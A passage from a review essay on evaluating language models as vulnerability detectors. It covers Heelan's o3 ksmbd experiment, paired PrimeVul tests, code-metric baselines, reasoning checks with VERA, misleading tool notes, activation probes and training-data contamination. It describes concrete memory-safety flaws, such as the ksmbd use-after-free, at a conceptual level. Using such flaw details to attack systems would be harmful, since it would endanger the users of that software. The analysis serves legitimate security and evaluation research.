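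The direct callers may not contain the needed fact anyway. In the three-file program, the function that adds the header directly calls the one that does the copy. Those two functions show the extra 8 bytes but not the limit of 256, which is one call further away, so a model given only those two would have twice as much code to read and still couldn't calculate the range.

Older test collections are even less suited to the question. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that PrimeVul excludes fixes that changed several functions, to isolate flaws in single functions. The paper also finds that simply adding surrounding code to the prompt helps little.

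Letting a model choose what to read may work better. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) summarises results from JITVUL, a benchmark in which agents could fetch callers and callees as needed. The agents did better than plain models on paired tests, where a model must judge both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly. Plain models often had higher F1 scores, which combine the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that are real. The paired test is more informative here because a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have an F1 score of 0.67 on an equal mix of vulnerable and repaired functions, but would judge no pairs correctly.

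### Heelan's test on ksmbd

An early test shows how much the amount of surrounding code can matter. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. The flaw is in the code for Kerberos, a system for confirming a user's identity. If a session is already valid when a client authenticates again, the code frees the memory that holds the user's record. The programmer seems to have assumed that later code would either replace the record or not use it, but sometimes it uses the freed record without replacing it.

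Recognising the flaw requires connecting three facts: a session can already be valid when this code runs, some routes through the authentication code don't create a new record, and other code can still use the old record. Heelan considered this a fair test because the flaw was not trivial, but a colleague could follow an explanation of it in ten minutes.

Heelan chose about 3,300 lines of code for o3 to read, including the function that handles the login command, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives and distributes requests. The prompt described ksmbd and asked for use-after-free flaws, the class this one belongs to.

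o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Heelan counted 66 runs in which it reported no bug, and 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's commands, about 12,000 lines, and it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. The larger amount of irrelevant code probably explains the drop, because the prompt contained the same three facts with the same chain of calls between them. The drop from 8 runs to 1 is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.035 on Fisher's exact test), but it was measured on a single flaw.

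In one of the other runs with the longer prompt, o3 reported a similar flaw in the logoff code, one that Heelan hadn't known about. SMB lets two connections share a session. When one connection logs off, the code waits only for that connection's requests to finish before freeing the user's record, but a request on the other connection may still be using it. In its report, o3 correctly connected the shared session, the missing protection for the record, and the incomplete wait.

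That report exposed a mistake in Heelan's repair for the Kerberos flaw. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the record after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still unsafe, because another connection could use the record in the short time between the two steps. Heelan went back to o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos flaw and found the same mistake in some and, in others, a note that clearing the pointer wasn't enough.

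The logoff flaw is good evidence that o3 could reason across code. The flaw was unknown, so o3 is very unlikely to have recalled it, and its report gave a correct chain of facts. Familiarity with SMB, a well-known protocol, may still have helped. The code contains a setting for shared sessions, but we can't tell from the test whether o3 learned about shared sessions from the code or already knew about them.

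These success rates are now of historical interest, because newer models do far better in the much larger projects of CyberGym-E2E.

A follow-up showed how much the choice of code matters. In *slice*, the security blogger noperator used a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to search all 26,400 lines of ksmbd for places where the program frees an object in one function and uses it in another. The tool found 1,722 candidates, and limiting the chain of calls to three levels left 217. GPT-5 Mini narrowed these to about 9, which GPT-5 examined closely.

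This process found the Kerberos flaw in all 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35. In one run it also reported a second possible flaw, which noperator hadn't checked. GPT-5 received about 3,400 tokens per candidate, compared with the 27,000 that Heelan gave o3, and each prompt already paired the relevant "free" with the relevant "use". The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5 is a newer model and noperator wrote the search knowing which flaw it should find. Still, the process depended on both the static analysis tool to connect distant lines and the models to assess which of its 1,722 candidates were real.

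### Does it help to make relations explicit?

The *slice* experiment changed both the model and its input. In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) varied only how they described the code to a single model, Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked the model whether each of 107 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, 55 vulnerable and 52 repaired, contained a particular class of flaw.

Some prompts contained ordinary source code, and others contained text versions of three structures that a static analysis tool extracts. A syntax tree shows how the parts of each statement fit together. A control-flow graph shows the order in which statements can run. A dependence graph shows which values and conditions affect which statements. For example, it can show that the program checks a length before using it to set the size of a buffer.

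| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source code | 53.5% |
| Control-flow graph | 68.0% |
| Dependence graph | 69.0% |
| Syntax tree | 72.1% |
| Control-flow and dependence graphs | 73.8% |
| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | 80.4% |
| Syntax tree and dependence graph | 83.2% |
| Dependence graph and source code | 65.7% |
| Syntax tree and source code | 69.3% |
| All three structures and source code | 73.5% |

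With source code alone, the model did little better than the 51.4% it would have scored by always answering "vulnerable". The best combination was almost 30 points better and used fewer tokens.

Explicit relations cannot be credited with the whole gain, because the source prompts included other code from the same file, while the extracted structures covered only the target function. The researchers also had to shorten 43.9% of the source prompts to fit their size limit, compared with 10.7% of the prompts that contained only extracted structures. The study did not test a prompt with only the target function's source code, which would have separated the effect of explicit relations from the effect of leaving out irrelevant code.

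The syntax tree contains no information about how values move between statements, yet it raised accuracy by 18.6 points over source code, probably because of the narrower selection of code or the layout. Adding the dependence graph raised accuracy by another 11.1 points, which is a better, though rough, estimate of what explicit relations contributed than the combined gain. With about 100 functions in each condition and one run per function, this 11.1-point gain could be partly due to chance.

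In one case, extra code misled a model. A repaired function in FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, checks a number before using it to reserve memory. Given only the extracted structures, the model correctly judged the function safe. When the researchers added the source code, the model called the function vulnerable because it focused on a size calculation in a different routine. The prompt was well under the size limit, so the check had not been cut off.

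Source code was sometimes useful, however. For double-free flaws, in which a program frees the same memory twice, prompts that combined source code with extracted structures were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the syntax tree and dependence graph. The extracted structures may have left out details about the order in which the program cleans up memory. All the tests used single functions. They show that a model can miss relations even within one function, but they don't measure how well explicit relations would work across files.

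### Failing to fetch a fact and failing to use it

A model that misses a cross-function flaw may have failed to find the relevant code or failed to reason across it. Heelan's test isolates the reasoning, because every prompt contained all the necessary code. On the smaller selection of code, o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs.

Agents can fail in both ways. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 801 functions, about half of them vulnerable. In one condition the model saw only the function, and in the others it could search the whole repository through Codex or Claude Code.

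| Flaws found | Function only | Codex with repository | Claude Code with repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | 21 of 82 | 26 of 82 | 39 of 82 |
| Double free | 16 of 53 | 12 of 53 | 11 of 53 |

Access to the repository helped the agents find use-after-free flaws, especially Claude Code, but it didn't help with double frees, where the differences are small enough to be chance. The agents were cautious about reporting flaws, and when Claude Code reported a double free, it was right 11 times out of 12. This caution contrasts with the very high detection rates that Lira and colleagues reported, and it suggests that those rates depended partly on how readily the models flagged code as vulnerable.

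The model missed a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth code, where a function locks an object, calls another function that can make the object invalid, and then uses the object again when it releases the lock. It classified the code as safe in all three runs under each of the three conditions. Its explanation, that releasing a lock doesn't free any memory, is true but ignores what the earlier call may have done. The agents could have opened the code for that call, so lack of access doesn't explain their failure. But the verdict alone doesn't show whether they never opened the code or opened it and misjudged its effect.

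Zhao and colleagues also built LeanGuard, a system that makes the model's bookkeeping stricter. It lists each dangerous operation and looks for a check or other protection that covers it. The model can comment on the list, but it can't dismiss a well-supported danger just by giving a plausible reason. With the same model and repository, LeanGuard raised the number of double frees found in Claude Code from 11 to 22. This suggests that many of the misses came from poor use of the available facts. However, the researchers wrote separate rules for each bug class, including lists of risky operations, so some of the gain came from their knowledge of these flaws.

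Researchers can learn more by asking a model for evidence as well as a verdict. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a model can query a map of the whole project and must name the parts of the code that support its answer. The paper reports that models rewarded only for the verdict during training learn to answer without this evidence. A correct answer is therefore weak proof that a model connected the distant facts, and its written reasoning needs checking too.

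Researchers could combine search records with repeat tests to measure how often an agent fails to find the deciding code and how often it fails to use it. Suppose an agent misses 60 of 100 known flaws, and its search records show that it never opened the deciding code for 35 of them. For the other 25, it read the code but failed to use it. The researchers could then give the model the missing code for the 35 and run it again. If it found 20 of them, search was the only obstacle for those 20, and the model would have missed the remaining 15 even if it had opened the right code.

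## Do models respond to the flaw or to the look of the code?

A model can also label a vulnerable function correctly without using the code that makes it vulnerable. Long functions with many branches and memory operations tend to contain more flaws than short, simple ones, so a model that flagged every long function would do better than chance. Surface cues are features that correlate with flaws without causing them. Length is one, and loop nesting can be another.

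Surface cues are an alternative to reasoning and prior exposure as an explanation for a model's success. A model that relied on them wouldn't trace program state or need to know anything about the flaw, the project or the bug class. It could still look quite capable, because many tests record only whether the verdict was right.

### The paired test

The paired test shows a model the same function before and after a repair, which removes most surface cues. In this invented example, `name` has room for 32 bytes.

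Before the repair:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t n) {
    memcpy(u->name, src, n);
}
```

After the repair:

```c
void set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t n) {
    if (n > sizeof(u->name))
        return;
    memcpy(u->name, src, n);
}
```

The old version copies `n` bytes however large `n` is, while the repaired version stops if `n` is larger than the available space. The name, arguments and copy operation are identical, so a model that responds to those will give both versions the same verdict. To pass, a model has to call the old version vulnerable and the repaired one safe.

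A model that calls everything vulnerable gets no pair right, which is worse than random guessing. If a model flags functions at random with probability p, it gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share, calling the old version safe and the repaired one vulnerable. At p = 50%, both shares are 25%. A score of 20% is therefore little evidence that a model can tell the two versions apart if it also reverses 20% of pairs, but much stronger evidence if it reverses only 2%.

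### Scores on PrimeVul, then and now

PrimeVul introduced this test, and the early results collected in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) were poor. Models with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples, got 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs right. They failed mostly by calling both versions safe. GPT-4 got 12.9% right when asked to reason step by step.

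Cichoń and Dmitruk then tested 68 newer models, including 61 open ones that they ran themselves. Each model saw one C or C++ function at a time, with no tools and no surrounding code. The table shows the results for four of the models on 1,000 pairs from several sources.

| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
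| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8, but it also reversed about six times as many. When Opus gave the two versions different verdicts, it was therefore more often right. For 37 of the 68 models, all of them open, the share of right pairs couldn't be distinguished from the share of reversed ones. 64 of the 68 gave both versions the same verdict more often than independent guesses would, which suggests that their verdicts depended largely on the code the two versions share.

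On 200 of PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-5.2 got 8% right, Opus 4.8 got 9% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. These scores are not clearly better than GPT-4's two years earlier, although models improved enormously on CyberGym over much of the same period. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 64 pairs involving use-after-free flaws. It also had trouble. It judged 59% of the functions correctly and flagged both versions as vulnerable in 33% of pairs.

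Extra training on security material may help. *MiST* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning on PrimeVul, got 2.8% or 13.5% of pairs right, depending on the prompt. A version that had also trained on cybersecurity material got 16.3% and 19.2%. This is some evidence that prior exposure helps, but the training of the two versions also differed in other ways.

A perfect score is probably impossible. Earlier work cited by Cichoń and Dmitruk found that many functions in such collections are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. No one measured how well human experts do on these pairs. The highest published score they found was 64% of PrimeVul's pairs. It came from a multi-agent system that first writes down what the code is supposed to do, so that the agents can compare the code with that description.

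### A classifier that only counts

A more direct test for surface cues is to build a detector that uses only those cues. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) described each function with 23 numbers, such as its number of local variables, loops and pointer operations. They trained a conventional classifier on these numbers and compared it with language models on PrimeVul's full collection of 224,533 functions, of which 2.7% are vulnerable.

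| Detector | Parameters | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7% |
| Classifier using 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.3% |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 7 billion | 18.6% |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5% |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 billion | 17.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | none | 4.4% |

The researchers fine-tuned all the language models except the two GPT models, which they only prompted. None did significantly better than the classifier, which takes ten minutes to train and has no information about what any line of code does. A classifier that used only the number of local variables still reached more than 90% of the full classifier's score.

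Weissberg and colleagues looked for further evidence that the language models also relied on code metrics, since equal scores alone don't prove it. They reconstructed most of the metrics from the models' internal representations of the code. Giving the models the metrics as extra input changed their scores by less than 0.14 points on average, so the metrics added no useful information.

They also measured how changes in the metrics relate to changes in each model's predictions, using the previous and next versions of each function in the project's history. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's prediction changes, 38% of PDBERT's and 25% of LineVul's. This doesn't establish the causal dependence that Weissberg and colleagues claim, because a real edit changes what the code does as well as how it looks. The repair to `set_name`, for instance, adds an `if`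 statement and removes the flaw, so a model's prediction could change for either reason.

The figure was close to zero for the two larger models, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these models used other simple features, because better analysis should have given them better scores. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it.

The study appeared at a 2026 conference, but it provides little evidence about 2026 agents. Its fine-tuned models date from 2022 to 2024, and each classified isolated functions without searching the project, running the program or writing out any reasoning. Weissberg and colleagues note that simple metrics may do so well on these tests because the tests leave out context that a better model could use.

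Agents also face tests that they can't pass by relying on surface cues alone. CyberGym is a kind of paired test, because an agent must find an input that crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one. A function's length might help the agent decide where to look, but not which input will cause the crash. Surface cues are therefore a poor explanation for working proofs of concept, even though they explain many verdicts on single functions well.

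### The "Semantic Trap"

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* examines whether fine-tuning teaches models the causes of flaws or only what vulnerable code tends to look like. The researchers call the second outcome the Semantic Trap. They built two datasets that share the same vulnerable functions. One pairs these functions with their repaired versions, and the other pairs them with unrelated normal functions.

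They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some versions learned only to give verdicts, while others also learned to write reasoning in the style of explanations by GPT-5.4, which had been shown the right answers. Here are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on vulnerable and unrelated functions.

| What the model learned to write | Safe functions in the test | Flaws detected | False alarms |
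|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Unrelated functions | 84.4% | 22.8% |
| Verdict only | Repaired versions | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| Reasoning and verdict | Unrelated functions | 61.2% | 26.7% |
| Reasoning and verdict | Repaired versions | 63.4% | 59.7% |

Without reasoning, the model performed well on unrelated functions but flagged nearly every repaired one. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of function that tends to contain flaws. Training with reasoning cut the false alarm rate on repaired code from 94.4% to 59.7%, but the detection rate fell by almost as much. The detection rate was 3.1 points higher than the false alarm rate without reasoning and 3.7 points higher with it. So reasoning mainly made the model flag less code, and barely improved its ability to tell a flaw from its repair.

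Training on the pairs themselves helped a little more. After this training, Qwen3-8B without reasoning detected 72.4% of flaws and raised false alarms on 62.5% of repaired functions, a gap of about 10 points.

The detection rate in the table rose from 84.4% to 97.5% between the two tests, though it should hardly differ because both datasets contain the same vulnerable functions. Perhaps the researchers split each dataset into training and test parts separately, so that some functions used for training in one dataset turned up in the other's test. The model might then have flagged a repaired function because it had memorized the almost identical vulnerable version. In that case, the 94.4% would partly reflect memorized training examples.

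Training with reasoning did seem to make the models less sensitive to the look of the code. The researchers renamed functions, added comments and inserted code that never runs, none of which affects the flaw. F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the models that gave only verdicts, and mostly by about one point or less for those that wrote reasoning. But the models that wrote reasoning started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall. Their reasoning also still contained mistakes about the order in which code runs and about what library functions do.

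### Do right verdicts rest on right reasoning?

Even a correct verdict may rest on mistaken reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe a short program that manages a cache. It calls a function that deletes an entry's key from an index, but a comment wrongly describes this as removing the entry. A few lines later, the program frees the entry and then writes the entry's name to a log, which is the use-after-free. A model correctly reported a use-after-free, but it relied on the misleading comment and placed the flaw earlier, before anything had been freed, so a programmer who followed its explanation would repair the wrong line.

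Two security experts read the explanations that four models wrote for 64 pairs of functions. Between 19% and 34% of responses relied on claims about unseen code that nobody could check from the function alone. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as an earlier CVE, in 44% of its responses, while the other three models hardly ever did. The experts judged 61% of Sonnet 5's outside claims wrong, which suggests that familiarity with past flaws can mislead a model as well as help it. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results give a rate that high only for Sonnet 5's outside claims.

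Free text is hard to check automatically, so Hu and colleagues built VERA, a system that makes a model record its reasoning in a fixed form. The model first lists the relevant pointers and memory operations. It then follows each path and records whether each piece of memory is unallocated, allocated or freed after every operation. Finally, it states which security rules the code breaks, then gives its verdict.

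These states give each bug class an exact definition. A use-after-free, for example, is any access to memory in the freed state. A memory leak occurs when memory is still allocated but the program no longer has its address. An ordinary program can then compare much of the record with the source code. In the cache example, it would find that the model recorded a change from "allocated" to "freed" at a call where the visible code frees nothing.

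VERA checks for eight kinds of error. Hu and colleagues applied it to six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The table shows how often each error occurred.

| Error | What the model did | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Left out or invented a variable, operation or starting state | 51% | 48% |
| Outside assumption | Treated a guess about unseen code as fact | Left out | Left out |
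| State change | Recorded the wrong state or the wrong order | 39% | 39% |
| Alias | Missed that two pointers lead to the same memory | Left out | Left out |
| Missing step | Skipped an operation that affects a tracked variable | 31% | 31% |
| Invented path | Referred to a path that it had not defined | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | Relied on code that never runs | 0% | 0% |
| Contradiction | Gave a verdict that conflicts with its own record | 64% | 59% |

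The checks for outside assumptions and aliases depend on another language model. They missed many planted errors, so Hu and colleagues left these checks out of this comparison.

The models made reasoning errors as often when their verdicts were correct as when they were wrong. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are often right for the wrong reasons. The data fit that conclusion, but the test made this result likely. In the smaller expert-reviewed sample, the models judged only 46% to 60% of functions correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. Many of their correct verdicts must have been lucky, and there's no reason to expect a lucky verdict to have better reasoning than an unlucky one. The result may not apply to an agent that finds a flaw and then proves it with a crash.

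Some of the errors may also be mistakes in filling in the form. A model can understand the flaw and still make a scope error by omitting an irrelevant pointer, or a path error by mislabeling a path. The high rate of contradictions is harder to explain this way, although a model could reach a sound conclusion and then enter the wrong answer.

The models often made the same mistake on both versions of a function. In at least half of the pairs, both verdicts contradicted the model's own record. This agrees with the paired tests, where the code the two versions share seems to determine most verdicts.

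The models might have remembered the right verdicts and made up reasons for them. Hu and colleagues added 269 pairs to the older benchmarks, including flaws from CVE records that they collected after the models' training. They report no significant difference in error rates, which suggests that contamination alone doesn't cause the flawed reasoning. But they give no figures for this comparison, so there could still be a small difference.

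### Why other studies rate explanations so highly

Models' explanations looked much better in other studies. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two reviewers read 210 explanations by GPT-5.4. One rated 205 of them fully correct, and the other 209. *ChainVul* (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to describe the causes of known vulnerabilities, and 98 of 100 descriptions gave the right conditions for triggering the flaw. The explanation scores in the study of callers and callees were similarly high.

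These studies graded different things. The GPT-5.4 reviewers scored whether the stated facts were true and recorded omissions separately, whereas VERA counts an omission as an error. *ChainVul* used its model to explain flaws already known to exist, which is easier than deciding whether code is vulnerable. The caller and callee study did not score any explanations of safe code.

Two further studies judge explanations by other standards. *Beyond True or False* (2026) compares the stated root cause with the true one and ignores mistakes in the intermediate steps. *DREA* (2026) compares the explanation with the documented flaw and counts it as wrong if it describes a different flaw, even one that might be real. It calls a correct verdict with a wrong explanation a "lucky hit". The model's account of the cache program would pass a test of its verdict or of the bug class it named, but fail a test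 of the root cause. An explanation that identified the right line but skipped an earlier memory operation could pass *Beyond True or False* and fail VERA.

Models may usually describe individual lines correctly but overlook some lines or draw the wrong conclusion from them, which would explain most of the disagreement. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found this pattern in a preliminary study of deepseek-chat. They checked 337 of its statements about the structure of short Python programs, such as which lines run, and found no errors. When the model examined 30 PrimeVul pairs, its statements about particular lines were almost always correct, and its errors were mostly omissions and bad judgements. It sometimes abandoned a correct judgement because a note from a static analysis tool suggested otherwise.

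### Trusting a tool's report

Such notes are another kind of cue because a model may accept them without checking the code. Liu and Gao studied this with 916 PrimeVul pairs and eleven model configurations from four companies. They attached notes to the functions and varied only whether the notes were true. In the `set_name` example, a false assurance would be a note on the old version that the function checks `n` before copying, and a false alarm would be a note on the repaired version that this check is missing.

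True notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, which could be chance. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by 11 points and the rates of four of seven other models by 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The improvement shows that the models could recognise the check that made the code safe, but often flagged the code anyway when they had no reason to look for it. Some failures on paired tests may therefore occur because the models didn't look closely enough, which an agent with more time and a better harness could partly correct. When Liu and Gao had a model verify each note separately before giving a verdict, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half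 as much, and that gain could have been chance.

### Signals inside the model

As a model reads code, each of its layers computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from activations, such as whether the code is vulnerable. It can make this prediction before the model writes anything.

Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, trained probes on PrimeVul for three open models. The GLM-5.3-Flash probe judged 60.0% of test functions correctly. It got 22.3% of pairs right and reversed only 2.3%. When the three models answered yes or no to the same prompts, their accuracy was close to chance, 7.4 to 8.7 points below that of their probes. VulTriage, which has GLM-5.3-Flash write thousands of words of analysis, reached 59.2% accuracy, but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled PrimeVul functions.

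Probes are better at picking the more dangerous of two versions of the same code than at judging a single function. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight code models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. They found a direction in the activations that ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 87% to 88% of pairs. On single functions, a probe ranked a random vulnerable function above a random safe one only about 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. Probes for telling bug classes apart typically scored about 88% on the same scale. These models seem to represent the kind of code much more clearly than whether it is safe.

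Length could explain some of the ranking success. Repairs usually add code, and in Cichoń and Dmitruk's collection the repaired version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter function as the vulnerable one would therefore have matched the result Melo and colleagues report on their own data. Cichoń and Dmitruk controlled for this by looking at 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%. Their probes still ranked a median of 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a simple method based on which words appear in the code. They scored the written verdicts of six models in the same way, and those verdicts ranked only 50% to 57% of pairs correctly.

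So the activations contain some information about the code, beyond its length, that the verdicts don't reflect. But on 125 pairs in which the repair removed code, the probes' median was only 55%. They had apparently learned to detect the kind of code that repairs add, such as an extra check. This helps recognise `set_name`'s repair, but a check can be present without preventing the flaw.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the signal. The researchers train the probe with the correct labels, so it may pick up information that plays no part in the model's own answer. Testing this would require altering the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the model's verdict changes, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do.

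The signal could reflect either reasoning or prior exposure. It could come from a partial analysis of the code, from knowledge of a bug class, or from memory of the function itself, which is possible because PrimeVul was public before these models existed. In Lbath and Amini's study, the probe's accuracy fell by only 1.3 to 2.7 points on projects it had not been trained on. This shows that the probe hadn't just memorised projects, but the underlying language model may still have been trained on them. Lbath and Amini plan to repeat the test on vulnerabilities disclosed after each model's training cutoff.

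## Do models find flaws that their training data did not contain?

Lbath and Amini plan to repeat their test on flaws disclosed after each model's training cutoff, which is the usual way to check whether a model is recalling flaws from its training data. A researcher compares the model's detection rate on flaws published before the cutoff with its rate on those published after it. A model that relied on recall would do well on the older flaws and badly on the newer ones.

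This comparison is easy to run and doesn't require access to the training data, which most developers keep private. But the two groups of flaws differ in more than the model's exposure to them, so neither a drop in the detection rate nor a steady rate is enough to establish whether the model relied on recall.

### Problems with dates

Newer flaws may be harder to find, because earlier audits have removed the easy ones from the same code. They may also be easier, because models now find many flaws themselves and a recent collection may include more of the kinds they are good at finding. That would raise the detection rate on newer flaws and could hide any advantage models get from remembering older ones.

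Training cutoffs are also vague. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, had to infer the cutoff of one Qwen3 model from its release date and a description of its training data. They put DeepSeek-R1's cutoff in December 2023, and *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts it in July 2024, but the two studies used different versions of the model. Even when the cutoff is known exactly, the training data probably contains much less about a flaw disclosed a month before it than about one disclosed five years before, because people keep writing about well-known flaws for years.

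A single flaw also has several dates, because its code, repair and CVE record may be published at different times. The XNU flaw went unnoticed for years in source code that Apple publishes, so a model with a 2025 cutoff may have been trained on the faulty function but couldn't recall the flaw itself, because no text had yet identified it. An open-source project may also publish a repair before the CVE record appears. A researcher who sorts by CVE date would then count the flaw as new to the model even though the repair was in its training data.

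### Using a second model to measure difficulty

A second model with a later training cutoff can help separate the effect of prior exposure from the effect of the flaws' difficulty. Suppose model A's training ended before the newer flaws became public and model B's ended afterwards. The detection rates below are invented.

| | Older flaws, public before both cutoffs | Newer flaws, public before B's cutoff only | Change |
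|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Model B | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| B's lead | 10 points | 13 points | +3 points |

Model B dropped by 12 points even though both groups of flaws were public before its cutoff, which suggests that the newer flaws are harder. Model A dropped by 15 points, so missing exposure accounts for only about 3 points of its drop, the amount by which B's lead grew.

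This estimate assumes that B's lead would have stayed at 10 points on harder flaws if neither model's training data had contained them. Other assumptions are just as reasonable. If B always found one-sixth more flaws than A, it would have found 52.5% of the newer ones without any exposure, and exposure would account for 5.5 points. If B's odds of finding a flaw were always the same multiple of A's, exposure would account for 2 points. Model B may also have learned other things from the later period, such as how a new part of the kernel works, so the extra points aren't necessarily due to recall.

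Small effects also take a lot of data to detect. A study would need roughly 8,200 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the 5% significance level, if the models' results were independent. It would need fewer if both models tended to succeed on the same flaws, but CyberGym's 1,507 would probably still be too few. Detecting a 20-point effect would take fewer than 200 flaws per group. The method can therefore show whether recall explains much of a model's success, but it will usually miss a small contribution.

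### Linux flaws from before and after 2025

Zibaeirad and Vieira's collection, CWE-Trace, uses the simpler comparison with a single dividing date. It contains 834 samples of Linux kernel code, one vulnerable and one repaired for each of 417 flaws. Two reviewers checked the samples, removed changes unrelated to security, and kept functions together when a flaw involved more than one. The older group has 628 samples from flaws with CVE numbers up to 2024, and the newer group has 206 from 2025.

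Eight base models judged every sample twice, once without a hint and once with a hint naming a bug class to check for. They had no tools and were not prompted to reason step by step. The first two columns of figures show the results without the hint, and the last two show the average of the results with and without it.

| Model | Older flaws detected | Older repairs judged safe | All older samples correct | All 2025 samples correct |
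|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 75.9% | 21.2% | 50.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 84.4% | 16.6% | 51.3% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 31.2% | 68.2% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.1% | 4.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral | 88.2% | 10.5% | 48.2% | 49.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 16.2% | 64.7% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6% | 36.6% | 14.3% | 9.5% |

The models averaged 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on the newer ones, so they did no measurably better on flaws that were public before 2025. But random guessing would score 50%. Two models scored well below 50%, largely because they often declined to give a verdict, which counted as an error. The others mostly gave the same verdict whatever the code contained. DeepSeek-R1 called nearly everything vulnerable, and GPT-4.1-mini called nearly everything safe.

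This is some evidence against recall, because a model that remembered the older flaws and used that memory would have scored above chance on them. But we can learn little from it about models that are good at finding flaws, since these eight had no success for either recall or reasoning to explain. Hu and colleagues' post-cutoff check with VERA has the same weakness, because their models also scored close to chance.

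The two groups also differ in ways that could hide an effect. The newer samples average about 61 lines of vulnerable code, compared with 109 for the older ones, which may make them easier. The dividing date is the same for every model, although CodeLlama's training ended around September 2022 and Llama 3.1's in December 2023, so some of the "older" flaws were new to these models.

Another of Zibaeirad and Vieira's tests shows that such differences can be misleading. They asked the models to rank the likely bug classes for each flaw and gave more credit the higher the right class appeared. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 5.8% on older flaws to 27.6% on flaws published after its cutoff. The newer flaws cover only 19 bug classes, compared with 74 for the older ones, so a guess is more likely to be right. That is a more likely explanation for the rise than less exposure to the newer flaws, which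 is unlikely to have helped.

### Does a CVE in the training data mean exposure to the flaw?

Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three models on each of five public collections of vulnerable code, producing 15 variants. They knew what each collection contained, so they could check exposure directly. About 60% of the older CVEs in CWE-Trace appear in at least one of the collections.

The fine-tuned variants showed no consistent advantage on flaws whose CVEs were in their training collections. After training on the LineVul collection, Qwen3-4B improved by 33.2 points on flaws whose CVEs were in the collection and by 36.0 points on the others. Most of this improvement came from giving a verdict more often, since the base model had given one on only 36.9% of the older samples. Llama 3.1 changed little on flaws whose CVEs were in its training collection but got worse on the others, as we would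 expect if prior exposure helped. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both groups.

One reason for the weak effect is that a CVE number can be in a training collection without the flaw. The collections include every function that a repair changed, all labelled with the same CVE number. Zibaeirad and Vieira counted 51 functions labelled safe for each one labelled vulnerable. For all eight LineVul flaws they checked, the training set contained only the safe functions, and the vulnerable one was in the test set.

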